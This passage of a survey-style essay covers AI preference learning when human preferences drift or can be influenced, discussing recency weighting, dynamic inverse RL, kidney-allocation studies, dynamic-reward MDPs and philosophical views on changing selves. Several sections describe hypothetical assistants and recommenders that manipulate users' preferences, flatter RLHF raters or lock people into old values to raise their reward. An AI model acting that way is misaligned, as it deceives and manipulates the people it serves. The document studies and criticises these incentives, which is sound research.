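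0.34 = 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c, so c = 0.25.

A quarter of her preferences have changed, and the rest of the disagreement is noise.

Birnbaum and Wan cite earlier experiments on gambles in which people reversed fewer choices between sessions close together than between sessions far apart. Slowly drifting preferences would produce this pattern, but errors that are equally common in every session wouldn't. But the method can't identify what caused a change. If roadworks began between two sessions, Nora's new answers would look like a change in her true preferences unless the question specified the road conditions.

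### Lag and noise

The simplest way for a robot to allow for change is to give recent choices more weight. Suppose each trip counts 0.7 times as much as the one after it. Nora's latest trip has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.7, the one before that 0.49 and so on. Her five noisy trips have a total weight of 2.77, and the 20 quiet trips before them have a total of 0.56. The estimated preference for quiet is therefore 0.56 / 3.33 ≈ 0.17, while a plain average gives 20/25 = 0.80.

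The weighted estimate uses much less of the evidence. Its reliability is that of a plain average over

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 3.33² / 1.96 ≈ 5.7 trips.

| Weight relative to the next trip | Estimated preference for quiet | Equivalent number of trips | Typical error if she steadily takes the quiet route 80% of the time | Noisy trips in a row, after 20 quiet ones, that bring the estimate below half |
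|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 0.80 | 25 | 0.08 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 0.56 | 16 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 2 |

With a weight of 0.7, the robot detects a real change after two trips. But someone who randomly picks the quiet route 80% of the time will sometimes take the noisy route twice in a row, and the robot will wrongly conclude that her preference has changed. With a plain average, the robot would rarely make that mistake, but it would need a month of working days to detect that Nora had really switched.

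Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, add this kind of weighting to DPO, the method that trains a language model directly on comparisons. They split the error into a learning part, which comes from having too little data, and a tracking part, which comes from using old data. Their theorem balances the two by setting the weight to

1 − √(B / (d × T)),

where T is the number of time steps, d is the number of reward parameters and B is a limit on how far those parameters move in total. With one parameter and 100 steps, a limit of 1 gives a weight of 0.9, and a limit of 9 gives 0.7. The catch is that somebody has to know B in advance, and how much people's preferences change is a large part of what the robot was trying to find out.

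In one experiment, Son and colleagues spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps, using one reward model to supply the preferences before a certain step and another to supply them afterwards. When the change was large and recent, the weighted method predicted the new preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than methods that ignored time. When nothing changed, it did as well as ordinary DPO. These results are encouraging for a method that adds only one number to the standard formula, but the researchers simulated the changes and defined the new preferences as correct. If the latest comparisons had come from tired raters, the same weighting would have made the model worse.

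### Drifting rewards

Instead of discarding old evidence, a robot can model how the reward moves. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, write the reward of being in place s at time t as

r(s, t) = α₁(t) × u₁(s) + α₂(t) × u₂(s) + …

Each u is a fixed map of how rewarding every place is, and each α is the weight on that map at a given moment. Every α follows a random walk, so it equals its previous value plus a small random step. The assumed step size plays the same role as the 0.7 in Nora's example. Larger steps let the estimate move faster but also make it follow more of the noise.

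They applied the method to recordings of mice in a dark maze with 127 junctions and end points. One group of ten mice was thirsty and could find water at one spot. From 200 of this group's trips, the method recovered a "water" map and a "home" map. Water mattered most when a mouse entered the maze, and after about six seconds home became more rewarding. The method found a "home" map and an "explore" map for a second group of ten, which had no water in the maze. It predicted unseen trips much better than IRL with a fixed reward in both groups.

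It needs more than a hundred trips to do this, and it combines them by assuming that the reward changes in the same way on each one. Nora changes her mind about traffic only once, so the robot has no repetitions to combine. The mice's preferences also may not have changed at all. A mouse that always wants water when thirsty and always wants to go home when tired has stable preferences, but its reward will seem to drift if the model leaves out thirst and tiredness. Whether a change counts as a new context or a new preference depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

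### Sudden switches

Preferences can also change suddenly. To detect this, the robot can compare two accounts of Nora's 25 trips. In the first, she has an 82% chance of taking the quiet route throughout. In the second, the chance falls to 18% after trip 20. Each of the last five trips is about 4.5 times as probable under the second account, so together they are about 1,800 times as probable.

The robot must also consider how often people change. If it expects a switch about once in 1,000 trips, a switch at exactly that point is now 1.8 times as likely as no switch at all. After only two noisy trips, the odds against a switch there would still have been about 50 to 1. The robot would therefore wait longer than with a weight of 0.7, but not nearly as long as with a plain average.

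Longer records may contain several switches at unknown times. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for the reward functions that explain the behaviour with as few switches as possible. In several simulated grid worlds, the rewards it found were easier to interpret than those from existing methods and transferred better. Looking for the fewest switches protects against false alarms but makes the method more likely to miss real switches.

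In *Handling Non-Stationary Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues (2020) tried to infer the changing aims behind decades of decisions about the water in Lake Como. They attribute the changes to outside forces, so these may also be partly changes of context. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that sudden switches between goals fit animal behaviour better than gradual change.

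### People who are still learning

A person's choices can change while her reward stays the same, because she is still learning how to get what she wants. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) describes inferring the reward from the way she improves. If Nora tries both routes in her first week and then uses the quiet one more and more, the shift shows that she likes it better, even before she has settled on it.

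The speed of the change is harder to interpret, since a strong preference and fast learning can look the same. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) estimate a learner's reward from a few recordings made at different stages, but they assume the observer knows the learning rule and how fast it works.

In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) found in simulations that treating a learner as someone with fixed habits made the inferred preferences worse. Modelling her as a learner gave good results in most cases, even when the model's parameters for how she learns were wrong. In some small examples, a learner revealed more about her preferences than someone whose behaviour had settled. To illustrate, an expert who always takes her favourite of three routes doesn't show how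 she ranks the other two, whereas a beginner who drops one at once and hesitates over another shows how she ranks all three.

### Who gets the kidney?

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on how much people's judgements shift, in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add.

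Each session had 60 such choices, and sessions were about two days apart. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the patients and facts in a new order each time. Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 participants, out of 1,410, who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Only 132 completed all five sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when one patient was better on seven of the eight facts, and less consistent when they found a choice difficult, weighed many facts or took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the changes weren't just random noise. The effect of difficulty doesn't show this, because Boltzmann-style noise also causes the most reversals when two options are nearly equal. The researchers also repeated questions within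 a session, which could have helped to settle this, but their stability score combines those repeats with the ones from different days.

They also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new pairs of patients. The score was

(actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

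If two models agree on 80% of pairs and chance would produce 50%, the score is 0.6. With 60 answers per model, some disagreement is inevitable even if nobody's preferences change. Scores also fell as the time between sessions grew, which is better evidence of real change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Keswani and colleagues then split people at the median on both measures. The 147 with steady answers and steady models came to rely more on whichever fact mattered most to them. The 153 who were unsteady on both kept using many facts and changed how much weight they gave each one.

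AI models predicted the unsteady group much less accurately than the steady one. When a small neural network was trained separately on each person, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. With a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, the gap was 5 points, but this model did worse than the individual ones for every group. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because people who contradict themselves are hard to predict whatever the reason. Predictions for the unsteady group also got worse the further ahead they went, which is more telling. This decline was clear for models trained on the first, third or fourth session, and less clear for those trained on the second.

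### Which changes should an AI follow?

Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should follow "legitimate" changes in preference, such as those that come from reflection, experience or new values, and ignore arbitrary ones that come from tiredness, wandering attention or bias. This means the AI can look for the cause of a change, but it doesn't settle which preferences should count when both the old and the new ones are sincere.

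Their own data show how hard it is to tell a changed preference from a noisy one. The steady group relied more and more on one fact, perhaps because people had worked out what mattered to them. In that case, an AI should give more weight to their later answers. But they could have made the same choices because they were tired of reading about kidney patients and had started taking shortcuts, in which case the earlier answers are better.

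Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons. This would help, but people don't always explain their own choices reliably. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the steadiest answers tended to say that more facts were important than their choices seemed to depend on. They may have been describing how they thought they ought to decide. If Nora says she takes the noisy route because she no longer minds traffic, the robot should take that seriously but still check for roadworks.

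## Which preferences should count when the assistant can change them?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Weeks later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. If she means it both times, an assistant that has correctly ruled out noise and false information still has to decide which request to follow.

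The assistant may also have caused the change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging good habits. So it soothes her, and she goes back to eating fast food without guilt. She is truly satisfied, but she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made the first request.

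The original assistance game can't settle this, because the person's reward parameter θ stays the same throughout the game.

### Letting the reward function change

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has a reward function R_θ for every θ the person could come to have. Its transition probabilities, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), cover changes in both the person and the world, so the assistant's action a can alter θ.

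They use θ for anything in the person's state of mind that affects her judgements, including her beliefs and moods. They would prefer to model beliefs separately, but existing reward learning methods mix all of these together.

A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps, including those at which the person no longer has that θ. Alice can therefore care today about what the assistant does after her preferences have changed. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach.

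The main example is Bob, whose assistant can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. Doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Each version of Bob judges the two actions as follows:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the assistant never to show him this material, even if he has become a conspiracy theorist, while converted Bob wants the assistant always to show it. No policy satisfies both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

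One option is to maximise reward as Bob feels it at each moment. The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100, because natural Bob sees it. Every later one gives a reward of 100.

| Number of steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

An assistant that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore change his preferences. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at the time of the click.

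Someone might reply that if the numbers are right, Bob really is better off converted. That assumes that we can add up a person's rewards over time and that both Bobs use the same units, which is the problem the flatmates had with dinner. Another example from the paper makes the assumption look worse:

| | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 5 | 0 |
| After the change | 25 | 20 |

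Both selves would rather the assistant did nothing. But over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The assistant overrules their shared preference because the changed self gives everything higher scores. If those scores measure happiness, some people would accept this result. Carroll and colleagues think the assistant should respect the selves' agreement, and they doubt that learned rewards are reliable enough for such comparisons.

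Making θ part of the state, so that a single reward function depends on the person's current preferences, does not necessarily solve the problem. The most natural way to do this scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which is the same objective that leads the assistant to convert Bob.

### Fixing the preferences at the start

It seems safer to learn Alice's preferences once and stick to them, since an assistant that will never consult her later preferences appears to have nothing to gain by changing them. This approach works for Bob if he starts in his natural state, because the assistant then never shows him a conspiracy theory.

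If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, though, the assistant keeps him one. Even if he drifts out of it and no longer wants to see the material, the assistant still scores its actions by his original preferences, so it converts him back. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, because the assistant would usually be asking Bob after it had converted him, when he would approve of the change.

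An assistant that serves a person's fixed preferences can also have a reason to push the person away from them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In their version, Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He never gets round to it, but his assistant could motivate him. Once he is living as a poet he hates it, and each further step is worth −10 to him. An assistant that serves his original ambition encourages him anyway and then keeps him writing.

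In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and aims for two. He always falls one unit short of his target, which is worth −1 to him. The assistant can frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three, and then he drinks two, as he originally wanted. But he is now anxious and still missing his target, so his situation is worth −5 to him.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, r(θ, t) is the reward that someone with parameter θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's parameter is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θ_H at the end.

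| Objective | Formula or rule | Motive | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Maximise Σ r(θₜ, t) | Each moment should suit the person living through it | Converts Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead |
| Final reward | Maximise Σ r(θ_H, t) | People judge best in hindsight | Converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Initial reward | Maximise Σ r(θ₀, t) | Ignoring later preferences should remove the reason to change them | Keeps a converted Bob converted, and pushes Derek into poetry |
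| Natural shifts | Maximise Σ r(θ, t), averaged over the θ the person would have had at step t without the assistant | People should be free to develop as they would have anyway | Pushes Derek into poetry, because left alone he would have stayed ambitious |
| Constrained real-time reward | Maximise Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies that leave the person's development unchanged | This rules out influence completely | Often allows only inaction, and stops the assistant helping people improve |
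| Myopic reward | Maximise r(θₜ, t) for the current step only | The assistant can't exploit its effects on later preferences | Pushes Derek into poetry, and plans poorly |
| Privileged reward | Maximise Σ r(θ*, t) for a chosen θ* | One set of preferences is the right one | Somebody has to choose θ*, and pursuing it can still push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every possible θ must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one θ without being worse for another | No version of the person should lose because the assistant exists | Often allows only inaction |

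The final-reward objective does worst in Bob's case because it judges the outcome by his final preferences, which the assistant can change. After one step, converted Bob gives his conversion a score of 100, while natural Bob gives inaction only 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, where raters score an answer after reading it, so a model can gain by flattering or misleading them as they read. The comparison is loose because it depends on what counts as a time step. RLHF looks like final reward if a step is one word fragment of an answer, but like myopic reward if a step is a whole turn in the conversation.

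Perhaps no general formula can replace human judgement here. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana hates the nudge, but it turns her into energised Diana, who wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Her numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and Bob's assistant to leave him alone.

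A fuller description could distinguish the two cases, for instance by recording that conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept this in principle, but they doubt that designers could include every morally relevant fact for an assistant that works in many areas of life.

### Why changing the planning horizon doesn't solve it

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than if the assistant had done nothing, even if this is only a side effect. Bob's assistant converts him only if it plans at least three steps ahead, so shorter planning would prevent this. It can also prevent other influence that takes many steps to carry out or whose rewards come too late for a short-sighted system to consider.

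Carroll and colleagues prove that the danger from long horizons is quite general. Their theorem covers deterministic environments in which the assistant can take an action that permanently changes the person. If the changed person can have a higher long-run average reward than the unchanged person could, an assistant that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will always change them.

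But a recommender with a short horizon also ignores the later harms of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A recommender that plans only one step ahead serves it anyway, and planning further ahead may prevent this. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to increase its reward by making users addicted, which takes many steps.

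Influence is sometimes optimal only at intermediate horizons, so a designer who tested only very short and very long ones would miss the problem. In one of the paper's examples, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing them gives -10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step and eventually dropping below zero. Over 5 steps, the total reward for influence is 4, so inaction is better. The total is 10 over 6 steps and 19 over 15 steps, so influence is better at both horizons. Over 16 steps it is only 15, and inaction is better again.

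It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last. If developers repeatedly retrain such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans over the whole session, even though each choice looks like a one-step decision.

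### Giving every self a veto

With ParetoUD ("UD" stands for "unambiguously desirable"), the assistant avoids choosing between a person's selves. This works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher and whom the assistant could persuade to do either. The future cook prefers cooking and the future teacher prefers teaching, but every version of Taylor would rather have either career than stay undecided. The assistant may therefore encourage one of them, even though this influences Taylor.

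The rule permits only inaction for Bob, because natural Bob rates even one conspiracy theory as worse than inaction. It also permits only inaction for Diana, so she stays on her couch. If Alice's first self objects to every burger, she never gets one, however sincerely she now wants it. When a person could change in more ways, more selves can veto an action, so the rule is likely to be strictest where an assistant has the most influence.

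Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action passes this test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That is reasonable for Bob's assistant but less convincing for a therapist or teacher, whose patients or students often dislike the process that helps them.

### What counts as doing nothing?

Several of these objectives depend on knowing what would have happened if the assistant had done nothing. That is fairly clear for a trainer who can stay silent, but a social media feed has to show something. Researchers have compared feeds with posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations, another company's system and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary".

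The choice can reverse the result. Suppose Bob's app showed him conspiracy theories by default before the assistant arrived. If we count keeping that default as doing nothing, converted Bob gets 100 per step from it and can't do better. Any policy that satisfies ParetoUD must therefore show him conspiracy theories at every step. The rule now requires what it used to forbid, even though the numbers in Bob's table are the same. Constrained real-time reward has the same problem, because it requires Bob to develop as he would under the default.

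A person's development without the assistant isn't neutral either. Alice would still see advertisements for burgers, so an assistant that kept her tastes developing as they would have without it would partly preserve the effects of that advertising.

Comparisons with inaction can still be useful despite these difficulties. A developer could check whether a conclusion holds under several baselines, such as a chronological feed and no feed. If different baselines led to different conclusions about Bob's assistant, that would show that somebody still had to decide what Bob is entitled to by default.

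### Do AI systems change what people want?

AI systems can change people's opinions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites three sets of experiments with human participants. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. Salvi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4, given basic facts about the person it was trying to persuade, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. In a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

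The last result is Bob's example in reverse, and most people would welcome it. It also counts as influence in the DR-MDP sense, so a rule against all influence would be too strict.

These studies show that AI can change people's views when researchers set it up to do so. There is weaker evidence that training a system to satisfy people teaches it to change them. Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied the incentive to change users in 2022, using simulated users of a recommender system. Two years later, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether recommenders in real use discover harmful long-term strategies. They point to clickbait and to sycophancy, where chatbots tell users what they want to hear, as documented behaviours that their theory would predict. But both can win approval without changing what anybody wants, so they have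 simpler explanations.

An assistant can influence people without trying to persuade them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology research showing that people often form preferences while answering questions about them. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if a doctor describes its survival rate instead of its death rate. After choosing between two options, they tend to value the chosen one more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference at first. If Alice's assistant asks her to choose between a salad and a burger, the question may change how much she likes each.

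### What philosophers say about changing selves

Philosophers discussed these problems long before AI researchers did, mostly by asking how a person should make decisions about her own life. Parfit considered the ideal of judging a life as a whole, without favouring any particular time, but thought it impossible in practice because a person always judges her life from some moment within it. He also contrasted two theories of rational action. According to the present-aim theory, people should act on what they want now, without giving special weight to what they will want later. According to the self-interest theory, they should do what is best for them in the long run, even if it conflicts with what they want now.

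Under the present-aim theory, Derek should take up poetry while he is ambitious but has no reason to continue once the ambition has gone. An assistant that followed this theory would keep updating to his current aims instead of holding him to his first ones. This would spare him years of unwanted poetry, but it would not prevent the decision that made him unhappy. An assistant that followed the self-interest theory would consider his unhappiness in advance, but it would need an account of what is best for him, and his two selves disagree about that.

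L. A. Paul argues that some experiences are transformative, meaning that they can change a person's values in ways she can't know beforehand. Becoming a parent is one example. On this view, Derek has no rational basis for the choice, because he can't know what a poet's life would be like for him and his standards will change once he has it. The assistant therefore couldn't learn what Derek needs to know by asking him more questions before he starts. Tomašev and colleagues also draw on Paul's work to warn that an assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences through which they would have grown.

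Richard Pettigrew is more optimistic. He proposes that a person choosing between futures should use a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. If the assistant gives converted Bob a weight of w and natural Bob a weight of 1 − w, showing him conspiracy theories is worth 100w − 100(1 − w) per step, and doing nothing is worth −100w + 10(1 − w). Showing them is better if w is above 110/310, or about 35%.

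Giving each self a weight makes the disagreement precise, but the result depends on who sets the weights. If each self's weight is the share of time it exists, the assistant can raise converted Bob's weight by converting him early. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Pettigrew was writing about people making their own choices, where nobody else stands to gain from creating a new self.

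Other philosophers ask when it is acceptable to influence someone else. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein suggest that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Bob's conversion passes this test because he would approve of it afterwards, and soothing Alice passes too. Pettigrew replies that the nudge may have corrupted the person's judgment, and suggests requiring her approval both before and after. Bob's conversion fails this stronger test, and so does Diana's nudge if we ask her while she is tired. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions.

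All these tests depend on whether some version of the person approves of the result, but how the change came about may matter too. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change. Alice might stop worrying about her health because her doctor gave her good news or because her assistant kept changing the subject. Her preferences could end up the same either way, yet most people would give the two changes different weight. A DR-MDP can represent this difference only indirectly, since its reward functions score what happens in the world and don't directly score moves from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores. Alice could then say that she is willing to change her mind about food, but not because an assistant wore her down.

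### Societies anchored to old norms

Lock-in could also affect whole societies if most people relied on assistants that had learned their values from the past. Tomašev and colleagues study this with a mathematical model. Each person has values V, the assistant has a model M of those values, and E stands for the values that best suit current conditions. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of friends, each step changes them as follows:

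- V moves by α(M − V) + w(E − V), so the assistant pulls people towards its picture of them while experience pulls them towards current conditions.
- M moves by λ(V − M), where λ is how fast the assistant updates its picture.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but in the model it measures how strongly the assistant influences its user. If E drifts steadily by v per step, people end up behind it by

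v × (α + λ) / (λ × w).

With the default values of v = 0.002, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 0.04 if the assistant has no influence (α = 0). It doubles to 0.08 if α is 0.1 and reaches 0.24 if α is 0.5.

The user may not notice. The gap between her values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ = 0.02, however strongly the assistant influences her. In the model, people stop using an assistant when it seems out of touch with them, but a gap of 0.02 leaves usage at 99.8%. Tomašev and colleagues call it a trust trap when the person and the assistant agree while both fall behind.

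They also consider what happens if institutions follow public opinion, so that E itself moves towards the average person's values at a rate κ. The speed at which norms change is then

outside rate of change / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ)).

If κ is also 0.05, norms change at half the outside rate when α is 0, a third when it is 0.1 and a seventh when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation, because people hold back institutions, which then give people less reason to change.

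The proposed remedy is to weaken the assistant's pull on a person whenever that person has not yet adapted to current conditions. In a simulation of a sudden change, this let people adapt, but the assistant later pulled them partway back because its picture of them was outdated. Combining the weaker pull with faster updates to that picture largely solved the problem.

The model is limited evidence about real societies because it assumes that one set of values suits each person's conditions best and that being closer to it is better. The assistant in the model can pull people only towards their past values, so it is unsurprising that less influence is always better when conditions keep changing. If a country were drifting towards persecuting a minority, an assistant that held people to older values might be valuable. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes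 morally necessary. Their remedy also requires the assistant to know E, so somebody has to tell it which new norms people ought to adopt.

### Steering preferences openly

Kanwal and Tran argue that since AI systems will shape preferences anyway, designers should govern that influence openly. Societies already do this in some areas, such as when schools try to teach fairness and self-control or public-health campaigns try to make people want to stop smoking. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways that are coherent, endorsed on reflection, grounded in good information, protected from manipulation and empowering when the future is uncertain.

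These conditions would help with some of the earlier cases. Converted Bob may endorse his beliefs on reflection, but they aren't grounded in good information. The assistant that soothed Alice also fails the conditions, because her worries about her health were justified.

Kanwal and Tran also separate preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Alice's request for a burger may be a short-term want that doesn't change her commitment to her health. If so, her assistant has good reason to remind her of her earlier instruction, and perhaps to ask again when she isn't hungry. If she has thought about it and now cares more about enjoying her meals than about living longer, a deeper layer has changed, and the assistant has less reason to follow her earlier instruction.

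Derek's case is harder because the conditions would probably allow the assistant to help him become a poet, and he would end up hating that life. His ambition is a long-standing part of who he is, he endorses it, and the assistant doesn't need to deceive him to encourage it. The assistant could tell him that many people who become poets regret it, and he might decide to go ahead anyway.

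## Must an assistant learn preferences in order to help?

Alice, Bob and Derek all have preferences that an assistant could learn, but learning them doesn't settle how to help. Some researchers think satisfying preferences is the wrong goal to begin with. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, argues this at length, while accepting that people's choices are useful evidence of what they value.

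### The case against preferences

A preference is a ranking that leaves out the reasons for it. Suppose Nora buys Fairtrade coffee instead of a cheaper brand. She may like the taste, or she may care about the farmers. If the shop replaces it with a Fairtrade coffee that tastes worse, the robot can't work out from her old ranking which coffee to buy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would model her decision in three steps: she judges the options by each value separately, weighs those values against each other where she can, and then chooses.

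A standard reward function also scores each moment separately and adds up the scores. Suppose Nora spends Sunday at home. If she promised on Monday to help Omar move house that Sunday, she has broken a promise; otherwise, she has had a pleasant day off. A reward function that depends only on Sunday's events must give both cases the same score.

Some preferences are poor guides because of how they arose or whom they affect. People adapt their preferences to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and an angry person may want to hurt somebody.

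Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather hold an AI system to the norms of its role, which the people it affects should agree on. For a general assistant, those are the standards of a good assistant. It should admit when it doesn't know what a user wants, leave hard choices to them, put their deeper values before a passing request, and refuse to harm others. They argue that RLHF already works partly like this, because developers ask raters how helpful or harmful an answer is, not what the raters want for themselves.

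An assistant that follows these norms still has to find out whether Nora wants coffee. The norms govern what it does with that information. The norms are also vague, so two good assistants could disagree about whether to encourage Derek's poetry, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list.

### Could a richer reward include all this?

The best reply is that these are faults of crude reward functions. If the designer adds "has an outstanding promise" to the state, the reward can penalise breaking the promise. It can also penalise harming others and depend on context. David Silver and colleagues argued in 2021 that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximising reward.

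This works for Nora's promise, but a richer reward is harder to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. She may prefer apples, but if rewards can depend on a whole history, her purchases fit equally well with a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence and 0 to every other. This adds to the ambiguity that already exists when people might be irrational. A richer reward can also be too hard to maximise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Modibo Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no practical computation produces choices that satisfy the usual axioms of rationality.

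If the reward depends on context and the assistant adds it up across contexts, the assistant also has an incentive to influence what users ask for. Suppose it gets an average reward of 0.9 when Nora asks for a recipe and 0.5 when she asks for help with her taxes. It gains 0.4 each time it persuades her to ask for a recipe instead. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking of outcomes within any fixed sequence of requests, but no preference between different sequences. They acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this at scale.

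It is also unclear how a norm should count within the reward. If "don't harm the neighbour" is one of Nora's preferences, strong enough anger might outweigh it. If it applies however angry she is, the assistant is no longer serving only her preferences. A defender of rewards can accept the second option, but then has to explain where the norm comes from, which is the question Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wanted designers to face.

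### When neither option is better

A reward function, however detailed, gives every option a number, so any two options are either ranked or exactly equal. People may not have such a complete ranking.

Suppose Nora has two job offers, one in a laboratory far away and one teaching near her family. She has thought about it carefully and prefers neither. The laboratory then offers another £500 a year. She prefers the improved offer to the original one, but she still doesn't prefer it to the teaching job.

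No single utility function can represent these preferences. If she prefers neither of the original jobs, the function must assign them the same utility. The pay rise makes the laboratory job better than it was, so it must now have a higher utility than the teaching job. But she still doesn't prefer it, so she wasn't indifferent between the original jobs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments that found such gaps in people.

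One objection is that other people could exploit someone with these preferences. Nora might swap the improved laboratory job for the teaching job, since she prefers neither, and then swap that for the original laboratory job. She would end up £500 a year worse off. She can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. This rule blocks the second swap without requiring her to rank the two careers.

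In their December 2025 paper, Benavoli and colleagues represent such a person with several utility functions. Let the laboratory job score 7 for career and 3 for family life, and the teaching job 4 and 8. If somebody forces Nora to choose, she gives career a weight w and family life a weight 1 − w. The laboratory job wins when

7w + 3(1 − w) > 4w + 8(1 − w), so w > 0.625.

Suppose her weight varies from day to day around an average of 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She then picks the laboratory job about 40% of the time. If the pay rise increases the job's career score to 7.1, she picks it 43% of the time. But if she compares the laboratory job with and without the rise, she picks the rise every time. A robot in the off-switch game would mistake her day-to-day reversals between jobs for irrationality.

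If she can answer that neither job is better, the robot can learn a separate utility function for each consideration. In one simulation, Benavoli and colleagues recovered two such functions from 100 choices, apart from differences that don't affect what the person chooses. With separate functions, the robot counts one action as better than another only if the action is at least as good on every function and better on at least one.

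With a single utility function, a robot that is unsure what a rational person wants always does best by waiting for her decision. The new rule guarantees only that no other action beats waiting. Suppose Nora will take the teaching job unless she decides that the laboratory job is better, and the robot could accept the laboratory job for her. Accepting scores 7 and 3, and waiting scores 4 and 8. Neither beats the other, so the comparison alone doesn't stop the robot from accepting. Benavoli and colleagues add that the robot takes no action when the options are incomparable. This leaves the choice to Nora, but if the laboratory's offer expires on Friday, doing nothing also settles the matter.

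### Giving people more control

An assistant that can't say which job is better could still ask the laboratory to extend its deadline. *AvE* (2020) makes this kind of help into an objective. Its assistants don't infer a person's goal. They try to increase her empowerment, which is her ability to affect what happens through her actions. A common way to measure it is

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A),

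where A is her action, S′ is a later state and H is uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the amount that her action reveals about what happens later.

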